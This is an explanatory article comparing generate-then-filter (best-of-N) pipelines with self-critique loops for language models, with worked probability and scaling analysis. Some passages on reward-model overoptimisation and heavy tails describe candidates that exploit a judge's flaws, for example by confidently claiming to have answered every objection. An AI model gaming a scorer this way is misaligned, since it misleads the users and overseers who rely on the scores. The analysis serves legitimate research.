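# Language models as filters or as critics: generate-then-filter pipelines compared with iterative self-critique

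## What a filter does and what a feedback provider does

A language model can evaluate answers as well as write them, and a system can use its evaluations in two ways. As a filter, the evaluating model reads finished answers and decides which to keep. As a feedback provider, or critic, it writes comments that the answering model reads before trying again. Developers use both methods to get better output from a model without training it further. An answer key or a test run can show whether a sum or a piece of code is correct. Open-ended tasks, such as writing an argument or a research proposal, have no such check, so a system often has to rely on the evaluating model's judgement alone. The same amount of computation can go to filtering or to feedback, and it is not obvious which improves the output more.

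### Sampling, judges and extra computation

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The program then draws one token from that distribution, which is called sampling, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random sampling is. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, and at higher values, repeated runs on the same task give different answers. Each complete answer is called a candidate. The generator is the model that writes candidates, or the role a model plays while writing them.

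Once training has fixed a model's internal parameters (its weights), its output depends only on its context, which is the text it is given, and on random sampling. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the surrounding program puts it into the new context. This explains most of the difference between a filter and a critic.

A judge is a language model instructed to score or compare candidates, whatever the result is used for. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 short critiques of position texts and rated them by hand. Their rubric covers, among other things, how central a point each critique attacks and how successfully it attacks that point. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a setup in which one model writes a new argument against a position text and a second model rates it, with the rubric and three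 already rated arguments in its context. The blog calls the resulting ratings fairly accurate. The second model is a judge used only for measurement, but it would be a filter if its scores were used to pick a winner from a pool.

Filtering and criticism both use extra computation at answering time, often called test-time compute. They leave the model's weights unchanged and call the model more times for each task. Current reasoning models do some drafting and checking within a single call, in the long working text they write before answering. The procedures below add further calls.

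### Best-of-N and its origins

The simplest filter procedure is best-of-N:

1. Send the same task to the generator N times, at a temperature high enough for the N candidates to differ.
2. Give the filter the task and each candidate, and record a score for each.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score, word for word as the generator wrote it.

For a task x, the generator independently draws candidates y₁, …, y_N, the filter computes a score f(x, yᵢ) for each, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. Variants keep the top few or compare candidates in pairs. All of these methods depend on over-generation, which means producing far more candidates than the system will keep.

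Generating many candidates and then filtering them is older than large language models. Langkilde and Knight (1998), in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, described Nitrogen, a program that turned a formal representation of meaning into an English sentence. Rules that always produce correct English are laborious to write, so Nitrogen's rules were deliberately loose. For a noun ending in a consonant and "o", they proposed both possible plurals, and a statistical component, built from counts of how often pairs of words occur together in a large body of text, favoured "photos" over "photoes" and "potatoes" over "potatos". Langkilde and Knight saw this "purposeful overgeneration" as a strength, although one sentence usually had trillions of variants, stored in a compact network, and most were awkward or somewhat ungrammatical.

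Heilman and Smith (2010), in *Good Question! Statistical Ranking for Question Generation*, credited the strategy to Langkilde and Knight, among others, and measured how much ranking helped. They used rules to turn sentences from encyclopedia and newspaper articles into reading-comprehension questions, then ranked the questions with a statistical model fitted to questions that people had labelled. Human raters found 27% of the 428 test questions acceptable, compared with 52% of the top-ranked fifth. The ranker worked mainly by removing nonsensical questions, whose share fell from 20.6% to 4.7%, and vague ones, whose share fell from 19.6% to 7.0%. The share of ungrammatical questions fell less steeply, from 14.0% to 10.5%. Ranking did not improve any individual question, and nearly half of the top fifth was still unacceptable.

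*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) extended filtering to large language models. The OpenAI team used GSM8K, its own collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They trained a generator on the problems, then drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They used these labelled solutions to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the system drew 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. This improved performance roughly as much as making the model thirty times larger.

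Two problems in that work recur wherever people build filters. The team labeled solutions by their final answers alone, so the verifier's training data counted some solutions with faulty reasoning as correct. The team also stopped training the generator after two passes through the data, because further training made its solutions too similar and a filter needs varied solutions to choose from.

### The self-critique loop

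In a self-critique loop, one model or copies of it take every role: drafting, criticising and revising. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote it down as an algorithm with one model and three prompts:

1. Give the model the task and a drafting prompt. The result is the first draft, y₀.
2. Give the model the task, the current draft yₜ and a feedback prompt. The result is a comment, fbₜ.
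3. If the comment contains a signal to stop, or the number of rounds has reached its limit, return yₜ.
4. Otherwise give the model a revision prompt, the task, and every draft and comment so far, in order: y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ. The result is the next draft, yₜ₊₁. Go back to step 2.

Inside the loop, the revision prompt contains all earlier drafts and comments, to keep the model from repeating its mistakes, while the feedback prompt contains only the latest draft. Worked examples in the feedback prompt steer the comments towards being actionable, meaning that they propose a concrete change, and specific, meaning that they point to the words to be changed. For a slow program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model comment identifies the loop as the problem and proposes the formula N(N+1)/2.

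The models in those experiments (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4) are long out of date, but the pattern is still in use. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), credits *Self-Refine* with formalising it and sorts later methods by the source of the criticism: the model itself, outside tools, other models, records of past attempts, or a search over parallel attempts. *CAF-Gen* (2026) applies such a loop to structured representations of arguments. A reviewer model returns "errors", which block acceptance, and "suggestions", which do not. Refinement raised the acceptance rate from 34.6% to 91.3%. Since the same reviewer guided the revisions and decided what to accept, part of that rise shows only that the revisions met the reviewer's own criteria. *CAF-Gen* also reports that the final version was better than the rejected one in every pair, and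 that the reviewer was sometimes too strict.

Best-of-8 with a separate score for each candidate takes sixteen calls, but the eight drafts can run in parallel, and so can the eight scorings. *Self-Refine*, with its limit of four rounds, takes at most nine calls, but they must run one after another, and the prompt for the last revision includes four drafts and four comments. Counting calls alone is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. A fair test gives both matched compute, meaning the same allowance of tokens, calls or operations.

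### One task, two runs

Suppose a user wants the strongest objection to this invented argument: "Cities should stop charging bus fares. Collecting fares eats up most of what they bring in, and people drive because the bus costs money. Make the bus free and drivers will switch, so the streets will clear."

In the first run, the generator receives the text and the instruction eight separate times. Five of its eight objections are that taxpayers would have to replace the lost revenue, which the text already partly answers. One predicts crowding and one predicts vandalism. The sixth objection, which addresses the middle of the argument, is that running a car already costs more than taking the bus, so the fare can hardly be what keeps drivers away, and free buses would mostly attract people who now walk or cycle. The filter scores the tax objections about 0.3 each and the sixth objection 0.8,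 so the program returns the sixth.

In the second run the generator writes a single objection, the one about taxpayers. The critic comments: "The text already answers this by saying that fares bring in little after costs. Its weakest step is the claim that people drive because the bus costs money. Question that instead." The generator receives the position text, its own draft and this comment, and writes a new objection that drivers pay far more for fuel and parking than a bus ticket costs, so abolishing the fare will not get them to switch.

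| | Filter run | Critic run |
|---|---|---|
| What the generator reads | The position text and instruction, eight times over | The same once; then the same again with its draft and the comment |
| What the evaluator reads | The position text and each of the eight objections | The position text and the one draft |
| What the evaluator sends, and where | Eight numbers, to the program | Three sentences, to the generator |
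| What the user gets | The sixth objection, unaltered | A text that did not exist when the critic wrote |

The two runs end at nearly the same objection, but they transfer very different amounts of information. The filter's eight numbers reduce to one choice among eight, which is three bits (log₂ 8 = 3), and the generator receives none of them. The critic's comment gives the generator the reason the draft fails, the sentence to attack and a rough idea of how to attack it.

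A filter and a feedback provider also cause different problems when they are wrong. A wrong score makes the user lose a better objection that was already in the pile, and no score can add one that is missing. A wrong comment goes into the generator's context and can spoil the next draft. If the critic had overlooked the sentence about collection costs and asked for more detail on taxes, the generator might well have added that detail. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed runs on programming and mathematics. They attributed 33% to comments that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to comments that proposed an unsuitable repair, and 6% to the generator misapplying good advice.

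### Telling the two apart

An evaluator is a feedback provider if anything it writes enters the generator's context, and a filter if nothing does. Its role depends on how the program connects the calls, and its prompt or output may look the same in either role.

Many judges write a critique before they give a score. Cooper and colleagues print a response in which Claude Opus 4 works through the rubric heading by heading, writing a paragraph of analysis and then a number under each. The analysis is there only to help the judge arrive at its numbers, so although it reads like feedback, the judge is a filter if the program then discards the analysis. The same paragraphs would become feedback if the program put them into the generator's next prompt.

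An evaluator that rejects an answer acts as a filter if the program then repeats the original prompt to draw another candidate, and as a feedback provider if the program adds the reason for the rejection to the prompt. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) includes both arrangements. A language model writes formal descriptions of planning problems. One pipeline evaluates the result immediately, while others first run it through a parser, a program that checks syntax, and send any error message back to the model for repair. The parser is not a language model and its messages don't assess the quality of the description, but it counts as a feedback provider because the generator reads its output.

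One evaluator can also provide feedback first and then act as a filter. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a large model proposes rules for catching another model's invalid outputs, and a validation step checks each rule. When a rule fails, the system prompts the large model again with the reason. If the rule still fails after a fixed number of retries, the system discards it.

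The test gives only a yes or no, so it does not distinguish a detailed review from a bare "wrong, try again". The difference in content matters a good deal in practice. Madaan and colleagues compared revision using their specific comments with revision using generic ones, such as a request to improve the code's efficiency, and revision using none. On rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On speeding up programs, the scores were much closer: 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. A generator can apparently make some improvements to code using only its own draft. Revision without comments involves no evaluator, so it is neither filtering nor feedback.

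The distinction is harder to apply when the surviving candidates go back to the generator as examples. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes a system for the grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes small programs, the system tests them on the puzzle's worked examples, and the best performers go into new prompts that ask for better ones, for up to 500 programs per puzzle. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes a later version, built with Grok-4, that replaces the programs with plain English instructions and generates new instructions from the best ones. If the prompts contain only the survivors, the evaluator has written nothing in them, so it still counts as a filter. But its choices affect what the generator reads, so the second-generation candidates are no longer independent draws, as they are in best-of-N.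 Adding the scores or the failed test results to the prompt would make the evaluator a feedback provider.

In tree search, the model writes several possible next steps, evaluates them and continues only from the promising ones. The evaluator is filtering partial answers if its evaluations serve only to prune branches and the generator continues from a surviving branch without seeing them. Tayal and colleagues nonetheless class tree search with verbal feedback, because the evaluations are in words.

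A fusion step puts several candidates into the context together and asks the model to write a new answer from them. In the bus example, the model might combine the point about car costs with the one about crowding. The output is new, so this is not filtering in the strict sense, and no evaluator has given feedback. Any weighing of the candidates happens inside the generator's own call. Some systems repeat the step many times, keeping a population of candidates and fusing small groups of them into the next population.

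Finally, a system can revise an answer and then choose between the original and the revision. Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues (2023), in *SCREWS*, built a framework around this possibility, with three modules:

1. Sampling produces a first answer.
2. Conditional resampling decides whether to revise it and, if so, produces a second answer with the first in view.
3. Selection picks one of the two to return.

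In the self-ask version of the second module, the model first says "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct, and after a "No" it gives a revised answer in the same reply. The verdict is therefore in the context when the revision begins, so it serves as one word of feedback. The third module is a filter that chooses between the original answer and the revision. It can undo a harmful revision, whereas *Self-Refine*, as Shridhar and colleagues point out, always returns the latest draft. Madaan and colleagues also found that when their models invented acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and damage another, and they mention scoring each quality numerically to help choose the output.

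Shridhar and colleagues found that revision had mixed effects when the system always kept the second answer. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, ChatGPT reasoning step by step got 71.6% right. Revising by the same method raised that to 73.0%, and revising by a different one, which splits the problem into sub-questions, raised it to 73.7%. When the first answer also used sub-questions, revising with them lowered the score from 71.9% to 71.3%. That drop is about eight problems, too few to prove that revision does harm on average. A stronger reason to choose between the two answers at the end is that revision made some right answers wrong.

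### Filtered answers as training data

A filter can also select training data. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), a model writes worked solutions to problems with known answers, the system keeps those that reach the right answer, and the model then trains on them. *V-STaR* (2024) also uses the discarded solutions, training a verifier on both the right and the wrong ones. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xerri and colleagues treat this data selection as a separate stage from refining answers at answering time. The distinction makes sense because the evaluator's choices now reach the generator through its weights and so affect every later task. Data filtering doesn't always mean keeping only the best candidates. To enlarge their collection of rated critiques, Cooper and colleagues had models write many critiques and had their best model judges score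 them. They then picked by hand, partly from the highest-scoring critiques and partly from those on which the judges disagreed most, because those were hard for the judges to score.

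## The mathematics of choosing the best of many

Best-of-N fails if the pool contains no good candidate or if the filter ranks a worse candidate above a good one. Elementary probability gives the size of both risks.

### Coverage

Suppose each candidate has the same probability p of being good enough, independently of the others. One candidate falls short with probability 1 − p, so all N fall short with probability (1 − p)^N. Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate in the pool is good enough:

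coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model writes a strong objection to a text 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 80 candidates is strong (the coverage) is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80%. For N candidates and a small success rate p, coverage is close to 1 − e^(−Np). It therefore depends mainly on Np, the expected number of good candidates, and a generator that succeeds half as often needs about twice as many attempts for the same coverage. Later attempts add less than earlier ones, so reaching 95% takes 149 candidates.

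The probability p applies to a single task, and averaging it over many tasks can be misleading. Suppose the model succeeds 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 2%, but coverage with 80 candidates averages only 48%, because extra attempts don't help with tasks the model never solves.

Real candidates also tend to repeat one another. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew 16 answers per question from a model that reads both images and text, using four sets of medical questions. At least one answer was right for 61.5% to 82.1% of the questions, depending on the set. One set offered five options per question. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 97% of the time, but the model's 16 answers did so only 64.7% of the time, so it must have repeated the same wrong options on many questions. Random guesses would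 still be useless as candidates, because the filter would have to answer the question by itself.

### What a pass is worth

Take a filter that passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates with p = 0.02, 20 are good and 980 are bad. The filter passes 18 of the good ones and 98 of the bad ones, so only 18 of the 116 survivors are good. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

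P(good | passed) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

This formula does not include N, so a system that returns a random survivor gives the user a good answer about 16% of the time, whether it drew 80 candidates or 8,000.

Bad candidates are so numerous that they make up most of what the filter keeps, even though it passes only 10% of them. Passing every good candidate would raise the share of kept candidates that are good only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1.8% would raise it to half. Adding a second filter with the current filter's error rates would raise it to 62% if the two filters' mistakes were independent, which is doubtful when both are prompts to the same model. The filter is still worth having if a person reads what it keeps, because it reduces 80 candidates to about nine, with a 77% chance that at least one of those is good.

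In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of programming tasks. They drew at least 50 programs per task from each of a range of models, kept those that passed the task's short test suite, and ran them through a much longer one. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those they kept. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's filtered programs are, the weak model can't catch up by sampling, even with unlimited computation. In many cases the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The ceiling applies to systems that accept any program that passes, and ranking the passing programs by some further signal could raise accuracy above it.

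Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted answers became less likely to be correct as the number of attempts grew, even though each attempt is a fresh draw, because easy tasks tend to be solved early and drop out. In their mathematical model, with values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (87% of attempts succeed) and 42% are hard (13% succeed), and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. An answer accepted on the first attempt is right 84% of the time. If the tests have rejected two attempts, the task is almost certainly hard, and an answer accepted on the third is right only 42% of the time. When they penalized a wrong answer four times as much as they rewarded a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation.

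### Graded quality

Arguments and proposals come in degrees of quality, so a pass mark throws information away. A simple model treats quality as a number with standard deviation σ among the candidates for a task. Rescale the filter's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Candidates with score s then have an average quality ρσs above the mean. The winner has the highest of N scores, so its expected advantage over a single draw is

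gain = ρ × σ × m_N

where m_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal numbers: about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.43 for 80. The table gives the gain in units of σ.

| Correlation ρ | Accuracy on random pairs | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.93 | 1.38 | 1.68 | 2.18 |
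| 1.0 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.43 |

The gain is proportional to ρ but grows very slowly with N, since m_N is never more than √(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. Going from 4 candidates to 80 multiplies the gain by less than 2.4. With 80 candidates and ρ = 0.3, doubling ρ to 0.6 increases the gain as much as raising N to about a million.

This affects how to divide a budget between drafting and scoring. Suppose a judge's single score has ρ = 0.3, and its errors are independent each time it scores the same candidate. Averaging four scores per candidate raises ρ to 0.53. Choosing the best of 20 candidates scored four times each then gains 0.99σ, compared with 0.73σ for 80 candidates scored once. Both options use 80 scorings, but the first needs only a quarter as many drafts. The advantage shrinks if the judge repeats the same mistakes, as one model with one prompt often will.

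People usually report a judge's accuracy on pairs instead of its correlation with quality. Under the normal model, one determines the other. Draw two candidates at random and take the difference in their quality and the difference in their scores. These differences are also jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the filter ranks the pair correctly when they have the same sign. After a change of coordinates that makes the joint distribution circular, the pair of differences points in a uniformly random direction. One line through the origin separates positive from negative quality differences, another does the same for score differences, and the angle between the lines is arccos ρ. The signs disagree with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so

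accuracy on random pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.59, so the filter achieves more than half of the gain from a perfect filter. The pairs must be drawn at random from the pool. If each pair has one clearly good and one clearly bad answer, accuracy will be higher and the formula will overstate ρ.

### What similar candidates do

Near-duplicates reduce coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is good. If 80 candidates amount to ten distinct ideas, each with a 2% chance of being good, coverage is 18%, compared with 80% if all 80 were distinct.

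A narrower spread of quality also makes the filter less accurate within the pool. If the score is quality plus independent noise with standard deviation τ, its correlation with quality is ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²), where σ is the standard deviation of quality. With σ = 1 and τ = 4/3, ρ is 0.6. If σ is halved and the noise stays the same, ρ falls to 0.35 and accuracy on random pairs falls from 70% to 61%. The gain from 20 candidates falls by about 70%, from 1.12 to 0.33, because σ enters the formula for the gain both directly and through ρ. A judge that does well on a benchmark mixing strong and weak authors may therefore do much worse on 20 drafts by one model on one question.

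Variety can be worth some loss of average quality. Suppose a prompt asking for unusual objections lowers the average by 0.3 and raises the spread from 1 to 1.3, with the same noise as before. With four candidates, the net gain is 0.63, about the same as the 0.62 without that prompt. With twenty, it is 1.39 compared with 1.12. Variety helps more in larger pools, which fits the way Cobbe and colleagues stopped training their generator before its solutions became too alike.

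A filter's error does no harm if it affects every candidate equally, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, checking a claim that every leading candidate makes can't change the winner. They also proved that if quality runs from 0 to 1 and the checks supply I nats of information about the candidates' quality beyond what the filter already had (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the expected quality of the chosen candidate rises by at most √(I/2), under a technical condition on how widely quality varies. Overlap between candidates does help if they differ only in their answers to the same few questions. With 64 candidates covering every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions, checking the six answers separately identifies the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 checks to exceed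 a 95% chance of success.

### When a larger pool gives a worse winner

Even in the normal model, the winner's score exaggerates its quality, because choosing the highest score favours high noise as well as high quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the expected quality advantage as the score advantage multiplied by ρ², the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. With ρ = 0.6 and N = 80, the winner scores about 4.0σ above average but is really only 1.46σ better. A developer who trusted the scores would overestimate the improvement by a factor of nearly three. The true improvement still rises with N, so this model alone gives no reason to stop sampling.

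Gao and colleagues found such a reason in practice. Their filters were reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth (the "gold" score) and trained smaller reward models on its preferences to act as filters. As N grew, the winner's gold score first rose and then fell.

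They plotted this against the distance of best-of-N from the base model, meaning the generator sampled once. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely best-of-N makes its output than the base model does. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the base model's outputs that a candidate beats on the filter's score. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of N it has density N·u^(N−1). The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density is

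KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 3.4 nats for N = 80 and 10 nats for N = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true value never exceeds log 2. The formula is nearly exact when the same text is very unlikely to appear twice among the N candidates, as with whole paragraphs of argument. Two paragraphs that make the same point in different words count as different texts, so the distance does not measure how much the ideas have changed.

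Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows d(α − βd), where d = √KL and α and β depend on the filter. They chose this form using pools of up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). In the normal model the gain is roughly proportional to d, so that model omits the βd² term. Larger filters and more training data both improved gold scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work gives no explicit law for the amount of data.

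One large pool of candidates is enough to trace such a curve. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes an estimator that considers every subset of size n within a pool of N candidates. The candidate with the i-th lowest score in the pool has the highest score in a fraction C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sum of the candidates' true quality, weighted by these fractions, estimates the expected quality of best-of-n. On an open-ended task, someone still has to judge each candidate's true quality.

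### Heavy tails

A larger pool is also more likely to contain a candidate that the filter badly overrates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is of average quality but has a feature, such as a confident claim to have answered every objection, that raises its score above that of any ordinary candidate. The probability that the pool contains at least one such candidate is 8% for a pool of 80 and 63% for a pool of 1,000. If ρ = 0.6 for the other candidates, the expected gain falls from about 1.34σ at N = 80 to about 0.72σ at N = 1,000.

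A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are relatively common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about candidates that score above a threshold, where the score is the sum of quality and an independent error. Selecting these candidates resembles best-of-N with a large N. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected quality falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises, because a huge score is almost always due to a huge error. If the error's tail is light enough (a normal distribution qualifies) and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality rises without bound.

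The independence assumption is strong, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. Without it, quality can stall even when errors are light-tailed. For example, quality could be normally distributed, and a filter could judge outstanding and terrible candidates perfectly but make large, normally distributed errors about those within one standard deviation of the average. Nearly all of the very highest scores would then go to these middling candidates, and quality would stall at about one standard deviation above average. The scores of the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

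Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed answers that are simply right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the filter prefers the right answer in more than half of right–wrong pairs, but for large N only the extreme scores matter. If both groups have normally distributed scores, and right answers score higher on average while wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The turning point is roughly

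N* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong answers, with standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turning point N* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, N* is about 3,000. Pairwise accuracy is nearly the same in the two cases (71% and 73%), so it is almost no help in predicting N*. The derivation assumes independent candidates and uses large-N approximations, so N* is a rough guide.

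Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used an open reward model to filter answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512, and on a set of harder reasoning tasks it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever that prediction was poor. With the penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 81.1% at N = 512. On the harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, at 22.1%.

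### Guarantees and their assumptions

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bounded the damage without assuming any particular shape for the errors. They assume that quality lies between 0 and a maximum R, and that the filter's mean squared error on the base model's outputs is ε². They compare best-of-N with some better model, and C measures how strongly that model favours texts the base model rarely writes. If N is large enough relative to C, the expected shortfall in quality is at most, ignoring constants and logarithms,

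R·C/N + √(N·ε²)

The term R·C/N reflects the chance that the pool lacks good candidates, and it shrinks as N grows. The term √(N·ε²) reflects over-optimisation. Best-of-N makes any given text at most N times as likely as the base model does, so it multiplies the mean squared error, ε², by at most N.

These are worst-case results, but Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N·ε²), and showed that for any N there are cases where it loses about ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.001, that is a loss of 0.01, while the best possible guarantee is of order ε, or 0.001. Best-of-N reaches this better rate only under a stricter assumption, that the better model never raises the probability of any single text by more than a modest factor. Their method, inference-time pessimism, reaches it without that assumption. It picks among the candidates at random, with probabilities that rise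 with the score above a cutoff, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion by measuring error and success differently. It defines error as the share of random pairs from the base model on which the filter disagrees with the truth, and success as the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the base model. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only sample and score, assuming that no single output of the base model has positive probability. A filter that is badly wrong about one rare text has a tiny pairwise error, and choosing that text counts as one loss however bad the text is, though it could greatly reduce expected quality.

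Sriraman and Block reasonably argue that the win rate suits open-ended work, where people can compare two answers but can't observe a true numerical quality. But the win rate hardly distinguishes a good answer from an outstanding one. Beirami and colleagues showed that it can't exceed N/(N + 1), because a fresh draw is as likely as any of the N candidates to be the best of all N + 1. A perfect filter already reaches 91% with ten candidates, which leaves little room to measure the differences that matter to someone looking for one exceptional research proposal.

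Their analysis still includes an over-optimisation penalty that grows in proportion to N. Sriraman and Block remove it by drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top N/M by score, with M fixed in advance. For N = 80 and M = 10, the method picks at random from the top eight. Extra candidates then make the cutoff more precise without limiting the choice to more extreme scores. The developer still has to choose M, and the best value depends on the filter's error rate. On open-ended tasks, the developer can measure that rate only by comparing the filter's judgements with human ones.

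## The mathematics of criticism and revision

Best-of-N selects a candidate without changing it, but a self-critique loop rewrites the answer every round and can damage a good one. The loop's value therefore depends on how often it improves answers and how often it makes them worse.

### A loop as a two-state chain

An answer counts as right here if it is good enough, and wrong otherwise. Suppose each round of criticism and revision repairs a wrong answer with probability w and spoils a right one with probability c. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced this distinction, using "confidence" for the chance of keeping a right answer (1 − c) and "critique" for the chance of repairing a wrong one (w).

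Let aₜ be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. The next round's right answers are the right ones that survive plus the wrong ones that the loop repairs:

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)·aₜ + w·(1 − aₜ)

The share stops changing when repairs and spoils balance, so that w(1 − a) = c·a. Solving for a gives the limit:

a* = w/(w + c)

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − w − c. Hence

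aₜ = a* + (1 − w − c)ᵗ·(a₀ − a*)

The starting share of right answers, a₀, affects the share after each round but not the limit it approaches. Suppose 60 of 100 first drafts are right. If each round repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones (w = c = 0.10), the first round repairs four answers and spoils six. If w = 0.30 and c = 0.05, it repairs twelve and spoils three.

| Percentage right after round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
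|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.10, c = 0.10 | 60 | 58 | 56.4 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 50 |
| w = 0.30, c = 0.05 | 60 | 69 | 74.9 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

The first loop loses accuracy even though its two rates are equal, because it has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. A round helps only if w/c is greater than a₀/(1 − a₀). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises steeply with initial accuracy. A system that starts at 75% needs w to be more than three times c, and one that starts at 95% needs more than 19 times. At 95%, a spoil rate above 1/19, or about 5%, lowers accuracy even if the system repairs every wrong answer.

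Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated both rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely followed the real curves. When they set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, it converged to the same level each time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared w/(w + c) with the accuracy one model finally reached on five sets of mathematics problems, and report an average error of 2.88%. If the rates come from the same long runs as the accuracy, some of that agreement is automatic, because once accuracy has settled, about as many answers must be repaired as spoiled, which makes w/(w + c) approximately equal to the average accuracy by arithmetic.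 Predicting later rounds from the first, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues did, is a harder test.

### Measured rates

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The table gives four of them, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). The last column shows the limit given by the formula if the rates stay constant over further rounds.

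| Model and task | Right at first | w | c | Right after one revision | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 87.6% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 87% |

The smallest model changes nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gains 25 points, because it starts with so few correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B corrects wrong answers at the same rate and spoils far fewer correct ones, but its initial accuracy is above its limit, so it loses accuracy.

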